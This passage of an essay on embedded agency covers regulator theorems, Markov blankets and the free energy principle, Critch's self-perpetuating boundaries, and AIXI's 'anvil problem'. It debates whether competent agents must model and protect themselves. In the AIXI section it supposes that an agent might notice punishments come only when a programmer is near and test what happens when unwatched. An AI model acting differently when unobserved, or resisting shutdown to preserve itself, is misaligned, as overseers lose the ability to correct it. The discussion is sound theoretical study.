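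Even within its scope, the principle may count too many things as models. Thobani's counterexample is the front suspension of a bicycle. The height of the ground determines the force on the spring, and the force determines the spring's length, so each ground height has its own spring length. Thobani counts regulation as perfect whenever the bicycle is on level ground, where the spring has nothing to respond to. The spring therefore satisfies the definition of a model, although it predicts nothing about the road ahead. For Thobani, a real model must make predictions about the system it represents, in a form the agent can use to guide its behaviour. This argument needs something close to that from an explicit model.

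The fan controller's $m$ tracks a fact about the robot's own hardware, since the heat comes from its processor. But the controller can't use $m$ to predict what would happen if the fan jammed. The principle also assumes a disturbance source that runs independently of the controller, and an embedded agent causes many of its own disturbances. If the robot can cool its processor by giving it less work, then $d$ is no longer an outside disturbance, so the standard theorem doesn't apply.

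Baltieri and colleagues prove a version without the assumption they find hard to motivate, in which the controller models the full system, including itself. Their "model" is a map that takes each state of the full system to the state of the controller within it. Read backwards, the map associates each controller state with all the situations in which the controller could be in that state. The only information it gives about the controller itself is that the controller is in the state it is in, so it is not the self-model that the argument from competence to self-protection needs.

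### A theorem for embodied agents

The theorem of Virgo, Biehl, Baltieri and Capucci does without perfect regulation and without a controller that runs on its own. Virgo and colleagues treat agent and environment as two coupled machines that move in discrete steps. The agent has a set of possible states $X$, a rule $r(x)$ that gives its action in each state, and a rule $u(x,s)$ that gives its next state after a sensor reading $s$. The environment has a set of states $Y$ and a rule $e(y,a)$ that takes its current state and the agent's action and returns its next state $y'$ and the sensor reading. One step of the whole is

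$$h(x,y) = (u(x,s),\,y'), \qquad\text{where } (y',s) = e(y,r(x)).$$

An observer then chooses a good set $G$ of pairs $(x,y)$. $G$ may restrict only the environment, as when a thermostat should keep a room between 19 and 25 °C, or only the agent, as when an animal's temperature must stay in range. The second case covers Ashby's essential variables.

Whether a system stays in $G$ depends on where it starts. Virgo and colleagues therefore define a regulating set $R$, which contains at least one pair, lies entirely inside $G$, and is never left: if $(x,y)$ is in $R$, so is $h(x,y)$. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists. (This $R$ is a set of states, unlike Conant and Ashby's $R$.)

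The model comes directly from $R$. For each agent state $x$, the belief map collects the environment states that can accompany it:

$$\psi(x) = \{\,y \in Y : (x,y) \in R\,\}.$$

When the agent is in state $x$, the observer credits it with the belief that the environment is in one of the states in $\psi(x)$. These beliefs must also change sensibly. Imagine a person who knows that the environment is somewhere in a set $B$, takes action $a$ and receives reading $s$. The person can conclude that it is now in

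$$\mathrm{update}(B,a,s) = \{\,y' : (y',s) = e(y,a) \text{ for some } y \in B\,\}.$$

The belief map is consistent if $\mathrm{update}(\psi(x),r(x),s)$ always lies within $\psi(u(x,s))$. The agent can forget some of what the person would know, but it must not rule out anything the person would still consider possible.

Similarly, $\phi(x) = \{y : (x,y) \in G\}$ gives the environment states in which the agent's goal is met. According to the theorem, the agent is a good regulator with sets $G$ and $R$ exactly when these beliefs are consistent, at least one agent state has a non-empty belief, and every belief satisfies the goal, meaning $\psi(x) \subseteq \phi(x)$. In the proof, consistency corresponds to the system never leaving $R$, the non-empty belief to $R$ being non-empty, and satisfaction of the goal to $R$ lying inside $G$.

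An unattended weather station on a mountain is a small example. Its electronics overheat if its vent is shut during the day and ice up if the vent is open at night. The station has three states: open ($O$), closed ($C$) and broken ($B$). It switches between open and closed every twelve hours unless damage breaks it, after which it stays broken with its vent shut.

| Station now | Time now | Damage? | Station next | Time next |
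|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Day | No | Closed | Night |
| Closed | Night | No | Open | Day |
| Open | Night | Yes, ice | Broken | Day |
| Closed | Day | Yes, heat | Broken | Night |

Let $G$ contain every pair in which the station isn't broken. The only regulating set is then $R = \{(O,\text{day}),(C,\text{night})\}$, because the other two pairs lead to damage. The belief map gives $\psi(O) = \{\text{day}\}$, $\psi(C) = \{\text{night}\}$ and $\psi(B) = \varnothing$. A person who knew that it was day, opened the vent and noticed no damage would conclude twelve hours later that it was night, and the station's attributed belief changes in the same way. The model is non-trivial because what the station "believes" depends on its state, and its survival depends on whether that belief matches the actual time of day.

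If the electronics are replaced with parts that tolerate heat and frost, all four combinations of open or closed with day or night are safe, and together they form a regulating set. With that set, $\psi(O)$ and $\psi(C)$ both equal $\{\text{day},\text{night}\}$. Neither state ever rules out day or night, so this model is as trivial as the doorstop's.

But the tougher station has other regulating sets. It also never leaves $\{(O,\text{day}),(C,\text{night})\}$ if it starts there, so an observer who picks this set can still credit it with knowing the time. A third observer can pick $\{(O,\text{night}),(C,\text{day})\}$, which the station never leaves either, and conclude that whenever its vent is open, the station believes it is night. These two observers have both applied the theorem correctly, yet they attribute opposite beliefs to the same station. Virgo and colleagues accept that different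 choices of $R$ give different beliefs.

The weather station also shows why, under the theorem, even a self-regulating system is assigned a model of its environment and not of itself. $G$ concerns only the station's own condition, but the beliefs are about the time of day because $\psi$ assigns only sets of environment states. The model can include beliefs about the vent and electronics only if the observer counts those parts as environment, and it still leaves out whatever remains on the agent's side.

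The theorem can apply even to the homeostat once it has settled, if the switches are treated as the agent and the magnets and the wiring that Ashby altered as the environment. Each switch position is stable with some wirings and unstable with others, so an observer can attribute to the settled switches the belief that the wiring is one that makes their position stable. While the switches are still searching, however, the magnets are outside their limits, and no regulating set includes those states unless the observer widens $G$ to allow them. The attributed model therefore appears only after the search has succeeded and plays no part in guiding it.

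Horibe and Suzuki make the related complaint that this line of work starts from a successful regulator and leaves open how such regulators arise. Their examples include Braitenberg vehicles, simple carts whose light sensors drive their wheels directly. With the right wiring, such a cart steers towards a lamp and appears to be seeking it. Nothing in its circuit represents the lamp's position, although an observer can read such a representation into its behaviour.

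Virgo and colleagues would agree that the cart needs no such representation. They reject Conant and Ashby's advice that a designer must begin by building a model, and they expect most systems to fall somewhere between a doorstop and a detective, whose beliefs about a crime change with every clue. They have no measure yet of where a system falls on that scale. Their proof also covers only deterministic systems, and they do not think the extension to chance is obvious. This matters for real hardware, since a robot whose battery might fail on any given day has no set of safe states that it is certain never to leave. (They also note a resemblance to the free energy principle, which describes organisms as if they were making statistical inferences about their surroundings.)

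### Shared information as a model

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) replaces the observer's beliefs with a count of shared bits. The count uses Kolmogorov complexity, $K(x)$, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $x$. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them, while a list of a million coin flips almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself.

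Ruffini treats the world $W$ and the regulator $R$ as two deterministic programs that interact for a fixed number of steps and produce a readout, such as a record of temperatures. (The letter $R$ now stands for the regulator's program.) Successful regulation makes the readout simpler. Its success is the gap between the readout's complexity with the regulator off and with it on:

$$\Delta = K(\text{off}) - K(\text{on}).$$

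The regulator contains a model of the world, in Ruffini's sense, if knowing the regulator's program shortens the description of the world's. The size of the model is the number of bits saved,

$$M(W\!:\!R) = K(W) + K(R) - K(W,R),$$

where $K(W,R)$ is the length of the shortest description of both together.

The main theorem concerns someone who sees the readout and wonders which world and regulator produced it, starting with the assumption that shorter programs are likelier. For any candidate pair,

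$$P\big((W,R)\mid \text{readout}\big) \le C \cdot 2^{M(W:R)} \cdot 2^{-\Delta},$$

where $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the pair. In words, the probability of a pair is at most a constant times two to the power of the shared bits minus the gap. If the regulator simplifies the readout by 20 bits and shares nothing with the world, the limit is about a millionth of $C$. Ruffini concludes that low shared information becomes exponentially unlikely as the gap grows.

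That conclusion is stronger than the inequality supports. An upper limit that rises with $M$ doesn't make pairs with a large $M$ probable. Ruffini's steps also give a tighter limit. The run with the regulator off shows that the world's shortest description has at least about $K(\text{off})$ bits, and a description of world and regulator together can't be much shorter. Every candidate pair therefore has a probability of at most about $2^{-\Delta}$, up to a constant, however much the two programs share. An earlier step in the paper supports Ruffini's idea better. If the lengths of the two programs are fixed, each additional bit they share roughly doubles the probability of the pair.

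This definition is broader than that of the internal model principle, because the shared information doesn't have to be a working copy of anything. An ordinary on/off thermostat lets a room's temperature drift within a band. It has no accumulating variable like the fan controller's $m$, so it lacks the model that perfect regulation would need. Ruffini still credits it with a compressed model of the house, because its rule fits facts such as that the heater warms the room and that rooms cool slowly.

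The shared information doesn't have to be usable either. A plastic casing moulded around a circuit board shares a lot of information with the board, since anyone who has the casing's design can describe the board's outline more briefly, but the casing can't predict what the board will do. Similarly, a large $M$ between a robot's controller and its body would show that the controller suits that body, but not that the controller could consult the information before trying a new movement. From this shared information, Ruffini derives a description of a regulator as an agent with a model, a goal and a planner, but calls it a "representation statement" and doesn't claim that the regulator contains a separate planner.

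No algorithm can compute $K$ for every string, so an experimenter has to estimate the gap with a file compressor such as gzip. The experimenter also has to choose the readout carefully. A device that cuts a robot's power greatly simplifies the robot's activity record by turning it into a string of zeros, but it also stops the robot from working.

### When an agent has to remember what it learned

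Of these results, johnswentworth's proposed repair to Conant and Ashby's theorem comes closest to requiring an explicit model. In this version, the regulator first receives data about the system and can keep only a memory of them. Later it receives a second piece of information that determines which task it faces, and it must act using only the memory and this new information.

Suppose a parcel robot senses vibrations in its wrist in the morning, and their pattern indicates either a 5 or a 60 per cent chance that a gear has cracked. If the afternoon's parcels are all light, the robot should do the same thing in both cases and can forget the vibrations. But the afternoon might also bring a heavy crate that is worth lifting only if the chance is 5 per cent. A robot that has to do as well as possible whichever job arrives must remember which case it is in.

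More generally, suppose that whenever two sets of data have different implications about the system, some later task would call for different actions. Then an optimal regulator's memory must preserve everything the data imply about the system's state. A memory that keeps nothing else holds exactly the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the data. The argument applies whether the system is a warehouse or the robot's own wrist, so an agent whose future tasks depend on the condition of its hardware must carry information about that hardware.

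The requirement applies only to optimal agents, and only to the facts that their tasks make relevant. The agent can store those facts in any form. A robot with two possible jobs could store the instruction "refuse the crate" and keep no representation of the gear. With thousands of possible jobs, its instructions would have to distinguish as many conditions of the wrist as a model would, and a compact model might take less memory. More recent theorems about world models in trained agents also assume that the agent can handle many different tasks.

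## Is a Markov blanket a physical boundary, and must the agent model it?

In the theorem of Virgo and colleagues, an observer decides where the agent ends and its environment begins. Supporters of the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle instead look for that boundary in the statistics of the system itself. They place it at the system's Markov blanket, and argue that anything with such a boundary will appear to infer what lies outside it and to act in ways that preserve it. If they are right, having a Markov blanket is enough to give an agent a boundary, a model and a kind of self-preservation.

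In symbols, a Markov blanket $b$ makes the internal states $\mu$ and the external states $\eta$ conditionally independent:

$$p(\mu,\eta \mid b) = p(\mu \mid b)\,p(\eta \mid b).$$

Friston's *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) divides the blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside.

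Suppose the parcel robot approaches an aisle that a pallet blocks half the time. Its camera gives the correct reading, "blocked" or "clear", 90 per cent of the time. The robot copies the reading into its memory with 90 per cent accuracy, and the brake follows the memory 90 per cent of the time. The aisle is the external state, the reading is the sensory state, the memory is the internal state and the brake is the active state.

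The memory holds "blocked" 82 per cent of the time when the aisle is blocked and 18 per cent of the time when it is clear, so the inside and outside are strongly related. But a technician who knows that the camera read "blocked" and that the brake is on can calculate that the memory holds "blocked" with probability 0.81/0.82, or 98.8 per cent. Looking at the aisle would not change that figure. As *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?* (2020) stresses, the two sides are independent only given the state of the blanket, and they still depend on each other through it.

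Nothing in the robot represents this blanket. The independence is a fact about the probabilities of four variables, and the robot needs only a rule for copying a reading and a rule for braking.

### From a blanket to apparent beliefs

Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020), in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, set out the argument in two moves. They describe the agent and its surroundings together by a state $x$ that drifts and also fluctuates at random:

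$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x) + \omega,$$

where $f$ is the drift and $\omega$ is the noise. They assume a steady state, in which the probability $p(x)$ of finding the system in each state no longer changes. The surprisal of a state, $\Im(x) = -\ln p(x)$, is high if the system is rarely in that state. The drift then takes the form

$$f(x) = (Q - \Gamma)\,\nabla \Im(x).$$

Here $\Gamma$ is the noise strength, and the term with $\Gamma$ moves the system towards more probable states. The term with $Q$, the solenoidal flow, makes the system circulate among equally probable states.

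The first move adds a Markov blanket. If certain solenoidal couplings across the blanket are absent, the drift of the internal and active states depends only on those states and the blanket, and it tends to lower their surprisal. The second move pairs internal states with beliefs. Each blanket state has an average internal state and a probability distribution over external states, so the first can stand for the second. The variational free energy measures how well a belief $q$ fits:

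$$F = -\ln p(b) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta \mid b)\big).$$

The first term is the surprisal of the blanket state. The second is never negative and measures the gap between the belief and the correct distribution given the blanket. Because the internal states drift roughly as if lowering $F$, an observer can interpret them as inferring the causes of the sensory states. The active states drift in the same way, so the system seems to act to keep itself in its usual condition. Friston and colleagues describe anything that exists as "actively seeking evidence for its existence".

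Each step needs its own assumptions, most of which Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, list explicitly:

| Step | What it assumes |
|---|---|
| Write the drift as movement towards probable states | A steady state, and random noise that has no memory |
| Separate the inside from the outside | Influence passes only through the sensory and active states, and these also make the two sides conditionally independent |
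| Describe the internal drift as lowering surprisal | No solenoidal coupling across the blanket |
| Treat internal states as beliefs | The most likely internal and external states correspond to each other |
| Treat changes over time as inference | The average drift describes how the most likely states change |

The apparent self-preservation comes mainly from the first assumption. Suppose a rock is $x$ degrees warmer than the ground and cools at a rate $kx$, while small random gusts disturb its temperature. In the steady state, its surprisal is $kx^2/2\Gamma$ plus a constant, so the drift $-\Gamma\, d\Im/dx$ equals $-kx$. The rock's ordinary cooling therefore lowers its surprisal. An observer can describe the rock as acting to stay at its usual temperature, but this description adds nothing to the law of cooling.

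Supporters of the principle accept that such things have blankets. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024), in *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, count planets among them, but call a thing cognitive only if its internal states also encode beliefs about the outside. Earlier work on the principle treated everything with a blanket as cognitive. A defender can also point out that a person hit with a hammer may heal and a rock will not. This difference is real, but it concerns self-maintenance, which isn't part of the definition of a blanket.

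Friston and colleagues claim only that one can always read a system settling into a steady state as approximately minimising free energy, not that it actually does so. This makes the model one that an observer attributes to the system. The steady state also describes how a system behaves while it persists, so it doesn't determine whether the parcel robot would resist a technician who tried to shut it down.

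### How memory breaks the blanket

The second row of the table contains two conditions: the inside and outside affect each other only through the blanket, and they are statistically independent given the blanket. Early work on the free energy principle treated these as one condition, but Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) prove in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* that neither implies the other.

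The parcel robot can violate the blanket condition even if all its information about the outside comes in through its camera. Suppose the camera takes two readings of an aisle that doesn't change in between, and the robot stores the first without error. The second reading, which is the current sensory state, is "clear". Given that reading alone, the chance that the aisle is blocked is 10 per cent. With the stored reading as well, the chance is 50 per cent if the stored reading is "blocked" and about 1 per cent if it is "clear". The inside therefore still carries information about the outside after the technician has taken the current sensory state into account. Any agent whose memory holds information about its surroundings that its current readings lack will violate the blanket condition in this way.

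Biehl and colleagues' counterexample has one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable. The internal and external variables don't directly influence each other, and every influence the first condition allows has the same strength, $-2/3$. In the steady state, the internal and external variables still have a correlation of about 0.15 given the sensory and active variables. In a second example, the internal and external variables influence each other directly, but the effects cancel, so the two are conditionally independent. A statistical blanket can therefore exist without any barrier to influence between inside and outside.

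Friston and colleagues concede that the two conditions are separate and reply that the principle applies only to systems that satisfy both. Biehl and colleagues also dispute the original 2013 claim that the internal state itself encodes a belief that matches the correct distribution over external states. They construct systems that satisfy both conditions but in which no suitable belief exists, and others in which the belief can be arbitrarily far from the correct distribution.

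The reply is that the belief belongs to the average internal state for a given blanket state, so the inference appears only on average. Friston and colleagues add that the size of the gap doesn't matter as long as it stays roughly constant, though they admit that nothing guarantees this. But the average internal state is a function of the blanket state, so Biehl and colleagues find it unclear whether the belief belongs to the inside or to the blanket. This objection seems hard to answer, because under the blanket condition the internal state adds no information about the outside beyond what the blanket state provides.

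Aguilera and colleagues looked for systems that meet all the requirements in the simplest setting they could find, where variables affect each other weakly and linearly. The blanket condition holds if one ignores effects that pass through two couplings, but usually fails once those are included. Removing the solenoidal couplings as well requires the influences between the agent's parts and the environment to be symmetric, which is unusual in living things. The requirement in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet. In their weak-coupling approximation, the average drift matches the actual change in the most likely external states only if there is no noise and the agent observes its environment without affecting it.

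They compare the weaker, "on average" version of the principle to the claim that a population's actions maximise fitness on average. Even if that claim is true, it is little help in predicting what one animal will do next, which depends on that animal's history.

Heins and Da Costa (2022) defend Markov blankets in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* by working out exactly when missing influences between variables produce a blanket in systems with a Gaussian steady state. One sufficient condition is that no solenoidal flow runs between the groups of variables. They also argue that if interactions are local, as between neighbouring particles, the terms that prevent a blanket will probably vanish as the number of variables grows. They leave open whether interactions in realistic systems are local enough.

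The other reply changes what counts as the blanket. In *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, Sakthivadivel (2022) accepts that the critics' derivations are largely correct, but conjectures that the principle would hold again if it were formulated for paths through time instead of momentary states. This would deal with the robot's memory, because someone who knows both camera readings learns nothing more about the aisle from the stored one. But the blanket would then be the whole history of the sensors and actuators, which no casing or membrane contains at a given moment.

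These disputes concern whether inference *emerges* from a system's physics. An engineer can also design a robot to minimise free energy, as *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) proposes, and give it a model of external states for planning its actions. Biehl and colleagues say their critique doesn't affect such designs. Such a robot may well have an explicit model, but it has one because the engineer built it in.

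### Does the blanket coincide with the membrane?

The mathematics doesn't require a Markov blanket to be a surface, though Friston and others often illustrate the idea with a cell. In *A Mathematical Walkthrough and Discussion of the Free Energy Principle* (2021), a bacterium's blanket consists of its membrane, its sensory surfaces and possibly its flagella. Aguilera and colleagues note that activity in the retina and the state of the eye muscles could together mediate between the visual cortex and an object across the room.

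*Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) distinguishes Judea Pearl's Markov blanket, a property of a graph of variables with no physical interpretation, from Friston's, which he interprets as the physical boundary of a system. Bruineberg and colleagues (2022) argue that work on the free energy principle confuses the two. Pearl's blanket is relative to the chosen model. A statistician can use it to decide which variables to measure, but showing that those variables form a boundary in the world takes a further argument. Raja and colleagues (2021) object that if researchers may draw the partition after the fact, they can describe almost any dynamics as inference, which makes the free energy principle hard to falsify.

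A direct test has to fix the boundary first and then check whether it works as a blanket. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, did this with a simulated chemical reaction that forms spots. The spots grow, divide, compete for raw material and die, so they are good candidates for simple organisms. Across 96,315 observations of spots, Pearson measured how much the average concentration inside a spot revealed about a ring just outside it, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

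| What the observer already knows | Remaining dependence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 |
| Flow of chemicals across the boundary | 0.130 |
| Concentrations at the boundary | 0.061 |

Knowing the state of a Markov blanket would bring the dependence close to zero, but knowing the concentrations at the boundary removes only about a fifth of it, and knowing the flow increases it. Pearson's explanation for the increase is that the flow depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides. If someone knows that one number is three more than another, learning either one reveals the other, even if the numbers were otherwise unrelated.

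Pearson did find a blanket further out. A band of surrounding fluid about as thick as a spot's radius removes nearly all the dependence between the spot and whatever lies beyond the band. But disks that Pearson placed in the gaps between spots also had a blanket, and it needed to be only two-thirds as thick. Because chemicals spread locally, a band like this would work around any patch of fluid, so it doesn't mark the edge of an organism.

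Pearson acknowledges that the test uses average concentrations instead of complete states, considers one instant at a time, and simulates chemistry without the noise that Friston's derivation assumes. A defender of the path-based version could fairly say that the test addresses a different claim. Still, it is evidence against the usual view that the membrane is the blanket, in a case where that view looked plausible.

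Boundaries also move. Biehl (2018) explains in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* that this is difficult for many formal definitions because they identify a structure separately at each moment and then have to match it with a structure at the next. This usually works for a lone glider in the Game of Life, but when two gliders collide, it can't determine which of them, if either, has survived. Biehl finds the same problem in Friston's 2013 formulation of the Markov blanket. A version of it arises for the parcel robot whenever the cloud company moves the robot's model to another rack, because a blanket defined by the old rack's variables would then surround another customer's program.

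Pezzulo and Levin, who are sympathetic to the principle, instead hold that processes such as autopoiesis generate an organism's boundary, and that the Markov blanket describes it statistically. This reading seems safer, because the blanket doesn't hold a cell together, and a cell could have one without representing where its membrane is.

### What a belief about oneself would require

In the free energy principle, an agent's beliefs are about external states. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa discuss an example from earlier work by Friston and others, in which an observer watches a fish search for food. In their account, the fish has beliefs about its surroundings and its movements but none about its own internal states, so it believes it is lucky that the water carries it towards food. The fish acts, and its blanket separates it from the water, but it doesn't represent itself as the source of its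 actions.

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa argue that a system can represent that only if it has beliefs about its own beliefs. They call such a system a metacognitive particle, using "particle" for anything that consists of internal states and a blanket. In the fullest version, one particle sits inside another. The outer particle's internal states $\mu^{(1)}$ encode beliefs about the world. The inner particle has its own sensory and active states, and its internal states $\mu^{(2)}$ encode beliefs about $\mu^{(1)}$.

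The parcel robot would have roughly this structure if a second program monitored its main model. The monitor might read how confident the model was that an aisle was clear, estimate how far to trust it, and make the model more cautious when that estimate was low. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa call this active metacognition, because the inner system can directly change the beliefs it monitors. In passive metacognition, it can affect them only through the blanket they share.

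They then propose that a joint belief about the outer particle's internal states and its actions is the mathematical counterpart of the sense of agency. Its strength is the mutual information between the two, which is zero if the system believes they are unrelated. A joint belief about internal and external states might also account for the sense of being separate from the world. A fish without beliefs about its internal states would have neither sense.

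The proposal identifies something that the basic blanket lacks, but it has gaps. A belief that one causes one's actions needs a causal direction, and mutual information is symmetric. It therefore can't distinguish a driver who turns a steering wheel from a passenger who watches it closely, because both people's internal states vary with the wheel. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also leave to future work the exact conditions under which metacognitive particles exist and simulations of how their beliefs change.

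A system can also have beliefs about its beliefs without having beliefs about its hardware. The robot's monitor could track the main model's uncertainty about an aisle but have no information about a worn gear in the wrist. And if the gear counts as part of the outside, an ordinary cognitive particle could have a belief about it without metacognition. Moreover, these beliefs are probability distributions assigned to internal states, and an observer can assign them without showing that the system uses them. Even a metacognitive particle may therefore have a model of itself only in the sense that an observer attributes one to it.

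Sandved-Smith and Da Costa expect such self-representation to have a finite number of layers, because each additional layer adds complexity that better predictions must justify. They conjecture that there will always be an innermost "cognitive core" that encodes beliefs, none of which are about the core itself. If they are right, no agent of this kind can have a complete model of itself, although it could still model its casing, its battery and most of its processor.

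### Critch's self-perpetuating boundary

Critch's definition of a living system, in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, also uses a blanket, but requires the system to maintain itself. Under the last condition, the interior ($V$) and the passive and active parts of the boundary ($P$ and $A$) must together carry out a decision-making process that perpetuates all of the system's defining properties, including this one.

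Critch's measure of inward leakage avoids the problem with the robot's memory because it counts only the information the environment adds beyond what the current interior and boundary already provide. The stored camera reading is part of the current interior, so it doesn't count as a leak. The measure therefore suits agents with memory better than a Markov blanket defined at a single moment does.

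To make the last condition precise, Critch introduces a decision rule $r$, which takes the current interior and boundary and gives probabilities for the next interior state and action:

$$r : V \times A \times P \to \Delta(V \times A),$$

where $\Delta$ denotes the set of probability distributions. Because $r$ ignores the environment, it can describe the system perfectly only if nothing leaks in. Critch measures how far the rule's predictions differ from what the system actually does and combines the errors over a period of time. If the total is small, then the boundary has stayed mostly intact, and the system's choices have not done too much to make the rule false later on. A matching rule for the environment describes surroundings hospitable enough for the system to survive.

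Critch's definition doesn't require an agent to have a self-model. Its variables are the complete physical states of the world, and Critch leaves simplified versions of these states, which an organism might hold in its mind, for later work. A cell that patches its membrane can satisfy the definition without representing the membrane.

Unlike Friston, Critch does not assume that living things minimise surprise. Critch argues that many organisms settle for what is good enough, and that they are more likely to exist because they tend to keep themselves working as decision-makers. A boundary also does not have to stay closed. Two single-celled paramecia can open their membranes to exchange DNA, and neither violates the other's boundary if each opens according to its own decision rule. Scott Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agrees in a comment that an agent should in part actively maintain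 its boundary, but he doubts that every part of the boundary is naturally either active or passive, since both the agent and its environment may control some parts, or neither may.

The definition of a living system includes maintenance, so it can't show that agents must maintain themselves. A competent machine that did no maintenance would not count as a living system. Critch avoids the word "agent" on the grounds that living systems are often not very agentic. A separate argument is that systems which perpetuate themselves last longer and so become more common. That argument is about which systems we should expect to find. It fits bacteria well, but the number of parcel robots depends on how many the manufacturer sells, and a robot that leaves every repair to a technician may sell just as well.

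The formal condition is also weaker than the verbal one. A rock satisfies it with a rule that describes how heat moves through stone, since the rock does nothing to make that rule false. A robot that accepts shutdown can also satisfy it. If its decision rule includes stopping when someone presses the off switch and staying off until someone presses it again, the rule still describes the robot correctly after shutdown, so its error remains zero. Ruling out this case would require adding that the system must keep running, and that requirement would need its own justification.

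## What happens to an agent whose model leaves out its own hardware?

A cell can repair its membrane without an explicit model of it, but cells don't plan ahead. AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, does almost nothing except plan, and its model of the world leaves out its own hardware. Any mistakes AIXI makes about its own safety can't be due to a lack of intelligence.

AIXI and its environment take turns. On turn $t$, AIXI sends out an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward $r_t$. Each hypothesis $\nu$ about the environment is a program that takes a sequence of actions and gives the probabilities of the percepts that follow. AIXI mixes all such programs together:

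$$\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

The weight $w_\nu$ roughly halves with each extra bit in the program, so AIXI starts out favouring simple worlds. Programs that predict badly lose influence as percepts come in. The double bar means that the hypothesis takes the actions as inputs and doesn't predict them.

In the notation of Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, AIXI then chooses

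$$a_t = \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\cdots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

AIXI considers every possible sequence of actions and percepts from now until a final turn $m$. It weights the total reward of each sequence by the sequence's probability, and takes the first action of the best plan. The formula sums over percepts because AIXI doesn't know which ones it will receive. It only maximizes over later actions, because AIXI assumes it will choose each of them by the same rule. The formula has no term for an event that changes how AIXI chooses.

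An environment that contained AIXI would have to compute AIXI's choices. No program can do this, because AIXI's rule for choosing actions covers infinitely many programs, including some that never finish. AIXI's hypotheses are all programs, so none of them describes a world that contains AIXI. Limiting the agent's resources doesn't solve the problem. AIXItl, a version that a computer could in principle run, considers only programs of at most $l$ bits that take at most $t$ steps per turn. Searching through them takes about $t \cdot 2^l$ steps, which for $l = 1000$ is more than $10^{300}$ times the limit for each hypothesis. Soares (2015) points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* that a world containing such an agent must also run for more than $t$ steps per turn, so the agent assigns that world zero probability.

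AIXI can still learn a lot about a machine that looks like itself. A short program can describe general facts about a much larger one, just as mathematicians reason about functions that no computer can calculate. But every hypothesis takes AIXI's actions as given, so AIXI can't represent that machine as the source of those actions.

### The anvil problem

Suppose AIXI runs on a computer in a laboratory, controls a robot arm, and receives rewards for scientific discoveries. It has dropped many objects to see what happens, and has never damaged its computer. It might then drop an anvil on the computer. Rob Bensinger discusses this "anvil problem" in *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue with a fictional defender of AIXI. According to Bensinger, AIXI has no hypothesis in which crushing the computer ends its thinking. It expects to keep receiving percepts, perhaps of the same laboratory, perhaps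 with a clearer view once the camera is out of the way.

A defender can answer that AIXI doesn't need a concept of death, because a program can predict a black screen and zero reward forever, and that prediction would lead to the same choices. The mathematics also allows for an ending. The probabilities of the possible next percepts can add up to less than one, which Wyeth and Hutter explain is because the interaction may stop.

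Bensinger's better argument is about probability. A program that has predicted everything AIXI has seen so far can be extended with a rule that all percepts stop when an anvil lands on the computer. Both versions fit the past equally well, but the extended one is longer. If the rule takes 20 bits, the extended version starts with about a millionth of the original's weight, and no experience short of the anvil will change the ratio. Xia objects that after the sequence 12, 10, 8, 6, 4, AIXI would readily predict 2 and then zeros forever. Bensinger agrees, but replies that an agent's life before a fatal accident rarely looks like a countdown; every punishment AIXI has experienced has eventually ended.

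This argument is weaker than it seems for the camera and the motors. If AIXI's best hypothesis already simulates the laboratory's physics, it needs no extra rule to predict that a crushed camera sends no pictures. The difficult case is an anvil that hits only the processor. A hypothesis has to insert AIXI's actions somewhere in its simulated laboratory, and the natural place is the wire from the processor to the arm. Nothing that happens upstream of that point changes the actions the simulated arm receives. AIXI could therefore predict exactly how the anvil will flatten the processor and still expect its actions to move the arm.

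### Rewards and pain as substitutes

Xia's first suggestion is to leave AIXI's beliefs alone and train it to avoid danger. The programmers could lower its reward whenever it starts to lift the anvil and raise its reward whenever it backs away from a volcano. AIXI would learn to act like an agent that understands that it can die.

Bensinger raises several problems with using punishments to teach AIXI to avoid danger. Some dangers give no warning, and some jobs require approaching danger. For example, programmers can't punish a robot for approaching cliffs if its job is to rescue climbers. AIXI would also learn only which dangers its programmers notice, so it would have no reason to avoid a threat that they were likely to miss. Small, temporary punishments don't rule out a large reward at the bottom of the cliff, and a good statistical reasoner might jump to find out. AIXI would also notice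 that punishments come only when a programmer's hand is near the button, and might test what happens when the programmer is away.

Xia then suggests stronger measures, such as starting AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger replies that the false belief would either spread and make AIXI afraid of harmless things, or fail as AIXI gathered evidence. Another idea in the dialogue is a special "DEATH" symbol that AIXI could receive as a percept. This has the same problem as the rule about the anvil, because a program that outputs a symbol AIXI has never seen is longer than one that doesn't.

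Hutter himself replies that a false theory of the mind needn't harm AIXI, since such a theory did people little harm. For most of history, people believed they had immaterial souls, and they still avoided falling off cliffs.

The reply is that pain protected them. People born unable to feel pain have the same beliefs about their minds as everyone else, but they injure themselves far more. Some poke their own eyes or jump from roofs, and others walk on a damaged foot until it becomes infected and a surgeon has to amputate it. This suggests that a correct theory of the mind isn't enough to keep someone safe.

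This helps AIXI's defenders in one respect, because engineers can give a robot something like pain. Pressure and heat sensors could send a negative reward whenever they detect damage. Engineers would not have to build a description of its body into AIXI, and the signals would work before AIXI had modeled their cause.

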